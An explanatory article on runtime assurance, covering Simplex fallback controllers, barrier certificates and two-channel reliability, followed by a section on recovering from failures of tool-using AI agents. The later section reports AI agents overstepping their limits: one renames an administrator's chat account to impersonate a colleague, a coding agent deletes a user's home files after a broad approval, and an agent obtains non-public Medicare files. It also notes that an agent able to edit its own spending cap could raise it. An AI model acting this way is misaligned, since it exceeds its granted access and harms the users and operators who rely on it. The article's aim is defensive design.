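This proof doesn't depend on the main controller's record or inputs, so it also covers inputs an attacker has chosen. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested the design on a model of a microgrid (a small local power network) whose main controller was a neural network. The microgrid stayed within its safety limits even under attacks on the neural network's inputs, and the fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

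### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

A state at this speed is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 40 metres away. If the decision module checks every half-second, the car covers another 10 metres between checks, so the module must hand control to the fallback whenever a check finds the obstacle less than 50 metres away.

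| Distance at the check | Distance at the next check if the main controller continues | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 52 m | The main controller continues |
| 52 m | 42 m | The main controller continues |
| 42 m | 32 m | The fallback brakes and stops the car 2 m from the obstacle |

The 50-metre limit holds only if the car does not speed up between checks. If the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car would cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 m/s and then need 46.2 metres to stop, so the limit would be 56.6 metres. The decision module has to use the highest possible acceleration in this calculation unless it can read the main controller's next command and use the actual value.

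The fallback's limit depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the time between checks. A car that has passed ten million obstacles needs the same 50 metres to stop as one that has never met any, whether or not its main controller recognises the obstacle.

The sensors must still detect the obstacle from at least 50 metres away. If fog reduces their range to 30 metres, the car must slow to 15 m/s, so that it covers 7.5 metres between checks and needs 22.5 metres to stop. The original example also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If it were moving towards the car at 10 m/s, it would cover 45 metres in the 4.5 seconds between the check and the car stopping, so the limit would be 95 metres.

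Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, separate two things engineers must prove about a design with a fallback. The decision module must run its checks often enough, and the fallback must bring the system back to a lower level of risk within a bounded time. Their method generates both proofs automatically.

### Computing the recoverable region

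For a braking car, one formula gives the recoverable region. For most systems, engineers need a more general method.

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could enter from a given starting point. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the algorithms produce a larger set that contains it. Yang, Islam and colleagues point out that the computation required tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that the overestimate tends to grow with the length of time the calculation covers. This is a serious problem for recoverable states, which must stay safe indefinitely. If the calculated set is too large, the decision module will treat many recoverable states as unrecoverable and hand control to the fallback unnecessarily.

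They therefore use reachability only for the short decision period and find the recoverable region with a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B never increases while the fallback is in control.

A system that starts with B at zero or below can then never reach an unsafe state. For the braking car, with v as its speed and d as the distance to the obstacle, a suitable function is

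B = v²/10 − d.

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, B is 40 − 60 = −20. After two seconds of braking, the car is doing 10 m/s and is 30 metres away, so B is 10 − 30, which is still −20. In a collision, d is zero and v is positive, so B is positive. Braking keeps B constant until the car stops, so a car that starts braking with B at −20 cannot collide. The recoverable region ends where B equals zero, which at 20 m/s is the 40-metre limit from before.

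For more complicated systems, a computer can search for a suitable function. Yang, Islam and colleagues did this for a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach a level of 11. The search took just over a second and gave a recoverable region from 0.04 to 10.97, nearly the whole safe range. Numerical errors can make such searches return wrong answers, so the researchers used a second program to look for states that violated the conditions.

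In their other example, a car has to stop for a sign at position 11.3. They found a certificate only after requiring the car to stop 1.3 units before the sign. The result is safe, but the fallback has to intervene earlier than the brakes require.

Engineers also have to choose when to calculate the safe region. Calculating it in advance saves time during operation, but the result tends to be cautious because it has to allow for every situation. Calculating it during operation can use current conditions, but may take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which engineers analyse the controller in advance and the system constructs the region from that analysis as it runs. Constructing the region took 0.028 milliseconds on average, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. A guarantee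 has to allow for the slowest case, which took 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times the average.

### Returning control to the main controller

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. This is safe, but a robot that braked for a rock would never finish its journey. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the main controller, a neural network, and lets it take control again. While the fallback drives, the network keeps outputting actions, which the system simulates instead of carrying out. The training penalises actions that would have taken the robot out of the recoverable region.

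One test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the rover needs 20 centimetres to brake, plus a safety distance of 20 centimetres and 1 centimetre for gaps between its sensors. The fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within those 41 centimetres. The neural network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, because the two controllers might keep swapping if there were a single threshold.

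The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural network alone from 1,000 starting points before and after retraining.

| Result of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have needed the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The obstacle layout was the same in training and testing, so the improvement is evidence about that layout. Phan and colleagues report that the network also did well, though not perfectly, with other layouts. The fallback's guarantee holds for any layout where the obstacles' shapes fit the assumptions about the sensors.

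### Using an unverified fallback

Proving a fallback safe in advance is often the hardest part of the design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each of the fallback's plans during operation. At every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a complete plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the system can safely maintain, such as standing still.
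3. The decision module simulates the plan, or uses reachability analysis if there is uncertainty.
4. If the plan is safe, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

The system always has a safe plan stored, even if both controllers have faults, as long as it starts with one and the decision module and its model of the system are correct.

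In one simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. When three aircraft used the networks without the new checks, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With the checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

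The checks can also reduce unnecessary manoeuvres. With four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their direct routes.

The checks could be too slow with many aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. With a decision every two seconds, that leaves time to simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft but only about seven seconds for 15, unless several processors share the work. Slow checks would leave the aircraft following old plans but would not make them collide.

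### Deadlines for controllers that adapt

A fallback can also take over too soon. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) studied a simulated spacecraft with a learned controller that adapts to faults in the actuators, the devices that move or turn the spacecraft. If an actuator starts pushing in the wrong direction, the spacecraft behaves badly until the controller adapts. The controller recovered from 97.8% of these reversals within the range of faults it had trained on, while a conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. But a safety shield that switches the spacecraft to a safe hold and keeps it there can prevent even a capable controller from recovering.

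Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline for recovery, using split-conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from a separate set of test runs. With 99 test recoveries, the 95th shortest recovery time will be long enough for at least 95% of new recoveries, as long as the new faults come from the same distribution. With the deadline, the controller stayed "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught cases where the controller did not recover.

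The deadline again depends on future conditions resembling past ones. For faults outside the original training range, a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time. If unfamiliar faults take longer to correct, the shield will interrupt more recoveries that would have succeeded. That reduces performance but not safety, as long as the spacecraft can still enter a safe hold when the deadline passes.

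### Combining a record with a simple second channel

A verified fallback can also support a claim of a much lower failure probability than a record alone can. At Sizewell B, either the protection software or its hardwired backup can shut down the reactor. The software has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults, but the backup is simple enough that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine evidence about two such systems, or channels.

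Let p_A be the main channel's pfd and p_B the probability that the second channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the main one does. The whole system can then fail only if the main channel fails and the second is imperfect, so

system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the main channel fails on a demand with probability p_A = 10⁻³, and the second channel is imperfect with probability p_B = 10⁻³, the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most their product, 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary channels would be wrong because they tend to fail on the same demands. Multiplying works here because imperfection is a property of the whole channel and is the same on every demand. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the main channel on one demand therefore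 doesn't change the probability that the second channel is imperfect.

The result averages two possibilities. The second channel is perfect with probability 0.999, in which case the system never fails. There is a 0.001 probability that the channel is imperfect, and the system may then fail as often as the main channel does, once in 1,000 demands.

The bound is especially useful when the inputs change. If every new input makes the main channel fail, p_A rises from 10⁻³ to 1, and that channel's record alone no longer limits the risk. With the second channel, the system's pfd is still at most 10⁻³, because a perfect channel doesn't fail on any input, including new ones.

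This argument holds only under several conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, stresses that the system must have a guaranteed safe state and that the second channel must be able to bring it there. The tests behind p_A must use demands from the real operational profile and detect every failure. Evidence for p_B can include a formal proof, but a program that matches its specification can still fail if the specification is wrong. If the second channel ever fails a test, the developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole channel.

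The two channels must also not share a weakness, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes and assume that both channels fail when one occurs:

system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

Guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends claiming a failure probability of no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes. With that value for C, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the original 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from C. In a Simplex system, the assessor would also have to count faults in the decision module, which could prevent even a perfect fallback from taking over.

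Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the developers were incompetent. If they were, both probabilities are 0.1; otherwise both are practically zero. Each probability then averages 10⁻³, but their product averages 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two averages. C must be large enough to cover such connections. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a second channel that is "quasi-perfect".

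### Hidden states and wrong models

A decision module can protect only against dangers that its sensors detect and its designers have defined as unsafe. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the complete state of the system. Their rover has 32 distance sensors, and its guarantee holds only if no obstacle protrudes more than a centimetre into the gaps between them. A thin pole could violate that assumption. A fallback designed to stop for solid obstacles would not have helped the Waymo car that drove into floodwater, unless its designers had also defined deep water as unsafe.

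If the main controller and its fallback share sensors, a sensor fault can disable both at once. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. A poor algorithm for removing false spikes from data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow caused the accident, and the software had no independently designed backup.

The model of the fallback can also be wrong. If the road is icy and the car in the table can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, it needs about 67 metres to stop. Since it starts braking 42 metres away, it will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. This can happen even if the decision module does every check correctly, because the checks use the wrong braking figure.

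Engineers can reduce this risk by measuring the brakes on wet and icy roads and using the worst result. This is much easier than predicting everything a neural network might do. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses this difference by certifying only a robot's recovery mode, so only that mode needs an accurate model. Even a perfect braking program cannot stop a car whose brakes have failed, and Yang, Islam and colleagues assume that the hardware is reliable.

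### Fallbacks that rarely run

A fallback may have a much shorter record than the system it protects. If it takes over once in 10,000 trips, it is used only about 100 times in a million trips. Even if it succeeds every time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its probability of failure on demand. A proof can make up for the short record, but many practical fallbacks have no proof, and their developers need to trigger them deliberately in tests.

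Such tests can give disappointing results. *RESCUE* (2026) examined robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The study returned to different moments in failed runs and either let the controller continue or switched to a scripted recovery. In one set of 66 failures, the recovery met the study's criterion for success from at least one moment in only 33. With a deliberately weakened controller, letting it continue met the criterion in 50 of 51 failures, while the recovery met it in 43.

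A fallback that runs often can make the main controller look safer than it is, as safety drivers do for driverless cars. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends logging both the action the main controller proposed and the action the robot carried out. The paper also warns that raising the alarm threshold to reduce interventions can conceal a decline in safety.

### Needless handovers and missing safe states

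Handing over too readily can also be dangerous. If a car's decision module runs two checks a second and wrongly triggers an emergency stop at one check in 10,000, the car will stop needlessly about every 83 minutes, and each such stop on a motorway could cause a crash. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that when either of two channels can shut a system down alone, the second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but may make an unnecessary one more likely.

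The braking car has a simple safe state because it can stop, although where it stops still matters. An aircraft has to keep flying, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having a group of aircraft fly in separate circles until a person can intervene. Fuel limits how long the aircraft can wait.

An artificial pancreas gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Phan and colleagues tested one in simulation with a fallback that switches off the insulin pump, the most extreme safety measure available. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the patient receives it. Their test counts a state as recoverable if switching off the pump will keep the patient's blood sugar from falling below 4 mmol/L. Switching off the pump doesn't protect against high blood sugar, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without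 insulin indefinitely, so someone has to restore treatment before the lack of insulin becomes dangerous.

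## How much can software agents undo after a failure?

An AI agent that pays bills, sends emails and edits files can pass a point after which no fallback helps. This recovery boundary is the limit of what a fallback or rollback can return to a safe state, much like the edge of the recoverable region in physical control. For an agent that acts through tools, the boundary usually lies between data its operator controls, such as the agent's notes and working files, and the records of outside services, such as banks and email providers.

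### One payment, four techniques

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00, the agent reads an $80 invoice from Harper Ltd. It picks the wrong line in the supplier list, and at 10:01 it tells the bank to pay $80 to Harmer Ltd. At 10:02, it emails Harmer to confirm the payment and attaches Harper's invoice. An accountant notices the mistake at 10:05.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, such as its conversation, notes and working files. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, saved one at 10:00. Restoring the checkpoint has no effect on the payment, but it can spare the agent from repeating work after an interruption. Zhang and Liu (2026) measured this on scripted tasks in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. When a task failed at its eighth step, the total was 16 actions if the agent started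 again and nine if it continued from the last checkpoint.

Rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint. If the harness restores the 10:00 copy, the agent's notes no longer mention the payment or the email, but Harmer still has both, because the checkpoint didn't cover the bank's records or Harmer's inbox. Rollback can make things worse. The agent now has an unpaid invoice and no record of paying anyone, so it will probably pay again. If it picks the wrong line a second time, Harmer will have $160.

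With staged effects, the harness holds the payment and the email in an outbox until a check approves them. If the check compares the recipient's account number with the one on the invoice, it finds the mismatch, and the harness deletes both items before they leave the company. If the check compares only the amounts, it approves the payment because both are $80, and the money goes to Harmer. The approval must also apply to the exact instruction the bank receives, or the agent could change the account number after the check. Staging doesn't suit every action. An agent booking a trip may need a confirmed flight before it can choose a hotel, so the harness can't hold the flight booking until the end.

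Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo directly. For example, the company asks Harmer to return the $80. If Harmer does, the company recovers its money, apart from any bank fees. But Harmer may refuse, or may have gone bankrupt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also notes that compensation can fail. The best compensation for the email is a second email asking Harmer to delete the first.

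### When the bank doesn't reply

Now suppose the agent tells the bank to pay the right supplier, but the bank's confirmation never arrives. The bank may have made the payment or may never have received the instruction, and the agent can't tell which. It risks paying twice if it tries again and not paying at all if it gives up.

Conventional software handles this with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. If the bank receives two requests with the same key, it carries out only one. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time. It may write "inv. #1042" the first time and "invoice 1042" the second, and keys calculated from the text would not match. The harness can avoid this by making the key from the supplier's identity and the invoice number.

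Two recent benchmarks measured how often agents duplicate actions. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the outside action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, attaching a key to every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

The operator also needs a payment log that rollback cannot erase. In Zhang and Liu's test system, the record of attempted actions is separate from the state that the harness restores, so returning to 10:00 would not remove the 10:01 entry. Even with this log, the right decision may be to stop. In some of their test cases, the checkpoint was good but the result of an outside action was unknown, and the rules allowed no way to continue. The system correctly stopped in all of these cases. The researchers had supplied the rules, so the test shows that a harness can enforce such a rule, but not that an agent would work it out. For the payment,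 stopping means asking the bank what happened before doing anything else.

### Where current systems draw the boundary

Wang and colleagues compare several recovery systems for agents, all from 2026 and most of them described in preprints. The table covers AgentRewind, REVISE, Cordon, Planarian and a design called Authority at Commit Time.

| System | What it covers | How it works | What it depends on |
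|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and an environment the operator controls | Restores both together and tells the agent about the earlier attempt | An environment it can copy |
| REVISE | A partly finished workflow | Redoes only the work that a change has made invalid | A record of which steps depend on which |
| Cordon | All the outside effects of one task | Stages them in an outbox and checks them together | Good checking rules |
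| Planarian | Local and remote state | Restores local state and carries out recorded compensations | Compensations that exist and succeed |
| Authority at Commit Time | Each proposed outside effect | Rejects proposals based on outdated information and prevents duplicates | A reliable central service |

AgentRewind could restore the agent's notes but could not recover the $80. Cordon could stop the payment before it was released, and Planarian could request the refund if somebody had defined one. A sixth method can prove whether a particular restore is safe, but only if the record of past actions is complete. None of these systems removes the need to find out from the bank what it has already done.

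### How often would restoring the agent be enough?

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The runs came from two public collections, and most involved answering questions or writing programs. For each run, they recorded where the error began and whether restoring the agents' own state to just before that point would have been enough.

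A local restore would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would have made the same error again after a restore. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared data that a local restore doesn't revert.

These numbers depend on the judgement of Claude, a language model, which read each run in full and filled in the record. No person has yet checked a sample. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 52 of those, although the two labels mark slightly different things. A model's choices are partly random, so some of the 56 might have succeeded on a second attempt, but nobody restored the agents and ran them again.

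The recovery rate of 35 in 95 is probably too optimistic for agents that make payments. The runs took place in isolated test environments (sandboxes), and none changed an outside system. If some of the 35 had also sent money to the wrong company, restoring the agents would not have reversed those payments.

In a case the paper takes from another benchmark, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the administrator's chat account it was using "Alex Turner", then sent its question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

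A harness also has to detect when to roll back and determine how far. The median error began about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. The usual response was to retry or make a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

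### Reports from real use

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed public information on 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 programs for running agents over long periods and 12 research prototypes. For each recovery method in each system, the review looked for a report by someone who had used it on real work. It found 128 reports, none for the research prototypes. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear.

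| Method | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Using logs to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
| Compensation | 0 | – |

Some of the failures happened when an undo command worked as designed but reverted more or less than users expected. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved changes too. In Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it.

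The table doesn't give failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, where people report problems and few would write to say that undo had worked. Two language models graded the evidence separately, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade. Biased reporting is less likely to explain the lack of compensation, because the review also covered each system's documentation. Three research prototypes had tested compensation for outside effects. None of the 38 other systems offered it, though two could clean up some of their own writes when a later step failed. A company that used one of these 38 systems to pay suppliers would have to arrange its own refunds.

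### Choosing a state to return to

The newest checkpoint may already contain the error. Zhang and Liu give the example of a document with an approved version, A, and a later edit, B, that failed a required check. If a tool then crashes, a harness that restores the latest checkpoint will bring back B.

They built four scripted cases like this and 20 more in which a language model wrote the documents. Restoring the latest checkpoint brought back the disallowed version in all 24 cases, while restoring the latest approved checkpoint was correct every time. Yet every final document passed its checks under both rules, because later repairs fixed the fault in B. No one could have told from the finished documents alone which rule the harness had followed.

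The perfect scores are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed every case so that the latest checkpoint was the wrong one. The experiment does show that clean final results can hide a bad recovery rule. The rule might do no harm with documents, where a later edit can fix the mistake, but a payments agent that resumed from a rejected supplier list could send money before anyone corrected the list.

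The same problem arises when developers replace the program an agent runs. Rejecting a faulty update leaves the current version running, and that version may be faulty too. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* tested this with 42 programs that had already failed a safety test. Two language models each proposed two replacements for every program. Both replacements also failed in six of the 42 cases with one model and in eight with the other. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program, which was correct, restored safety.

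A version that was safe earlier may not be safe now. In another experiment, programs saved the result of a permission check to avoid repeating it. This worked until the researchers let someone else withdraw the permission, because the saved result did not reflect the withdrawal. In 22 of 48 histories, a selection rule based on old test scores kept choosing an unsafe program even though the archive contained a correct one. Choosing by current test results removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but separate tests with new combinations of events still found six unsafe programs among the 48.

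An operator should therefore test an old version under current rules before restoring it, and pause the agent if no version passes. The experiments covered small permission-checking tasks that each began with a correct program. A company whose first version was also faulty would have no safe version to restore and would have to pause the agent.

### Putting a limit on the loss

A spending limit can bound the cost of a mistake that nobody predicted. Suppose the payment service accepts at most 20 payments a minute from the agent and rejects any payment above $100. If the company detects a fault and stops the agent within five minutes, the most it can lose is

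20 payments a minute × $100 × 5 minutes = $10,000.

This figure does not depend on the agent's record. It would be the same whether the agent had made a million correct payments or had sent every payment to the wrong account because of an unfamiliar invoice format.

This depends on the payment service enforcing the cap, because an agent that can edit its own cap can raise it. The cap must also cover every way the agent can spend, including any company credit card it can use. If 50 agents each have their own cap and share a fault, they can lose $500,000 between them. If the service counts payments by clock minute, a five-minute period that starts partway through a minute overlaps six clock minutes, so the agent could make 120 payments and lose $12,000.

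The five minutes must include the time to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the agent, and must also account for any payments still waiting in a queue. If that takes an hour, the limit is $120,000. If the fault begins on Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 48 hours, the limit is $5.76 million.

Detection time is the harder assumption to justify, because a monitor may miss an unfamiliar fault. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies tools that return a wrong answer in the right format, such as a negative price. The monitors learn rules from normal runs or take them from public data descriptions. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor warns the agent and lists other tools it could try. In tests with deliberately inserted faults, four models completed 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) without the monitors and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them.

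The monitors did less well on a second set of faults, which the researchers based on a published list of real incidents. The person who wrote these faults had not seen which kinds of rule the monitors used. The monitors detected about 46% of them, including 25 of 30 in structured values such as numbers but only six of 27 hidden in plausible text. The missed faults had no detection time to put into the formula.

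A limit on total spending does not depend on this assumption. If the agent can pay only from an account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft, it cannot lose more than $10,000, even if nobody notices the fault. The limit is inconvenient, though. The agent will stop whenever the account is empty, and somebody has to check the past payments before adding money, because an automatic top-up would remove the limit.

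All these figures count only the money sent. They leave out the cost incurred when a supplier stops deliveries because its own invoice is still unpaid.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Harmer has also read Harper's invoice, including its prices, and a refund will not change that. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't make a competitor forget a price list or a stranger forget a medical record. Nor can anyone reverse the disclosure of the non-public Medicare files that an OpenAI agent obtained in June. If an agent enters the wrong dose in a hospital's prescribing system and a nurse gives it, correcting the entry will not reverse the injury.

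Rate limits help less here. The $10,000 calculation works because each payment has a maximum cost. The harm from an email has no such maximum, since a single message can contain a whole customer database, and a limit of one email a minute would still allow that message. Quick detection doesn't help either if the first action does all the harm.

Such actions have to be checked before they are carried out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an action go ahead only if every relevant control approves it, so a missing answer counts as a refusal. Before an action, the system can pause, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request or postpone it. It can also consider the agent's earlier actions. For example, an agent that has read confidential files may lose the ability to send anything outside the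 company for the rest of the session, even if each step would be acceptable by itself. The paper includes measurements of the central decision program but leaves a test of the full system with working agents to later research.

A check beforehand can fail too. One report in Hapuarachchi's review describes a user of Gemini CLI, a coding agent, who clicked "allow always" when a software installation got stuck. The agent then ran a command that deleted files in the user's home folders. The user had meant to approve an installation, but the approval covered much more. If the agent had needed separate approval for each irreversible action, the user could have seen the deletion command before it ran, though people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

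Removing the agent's access is more reliable than checking each request. An agent that cannot reach the customer database cannot leak it, whatever input it receives. But a person, or a simpler program with narrower access, then has to do the work that needs the database.
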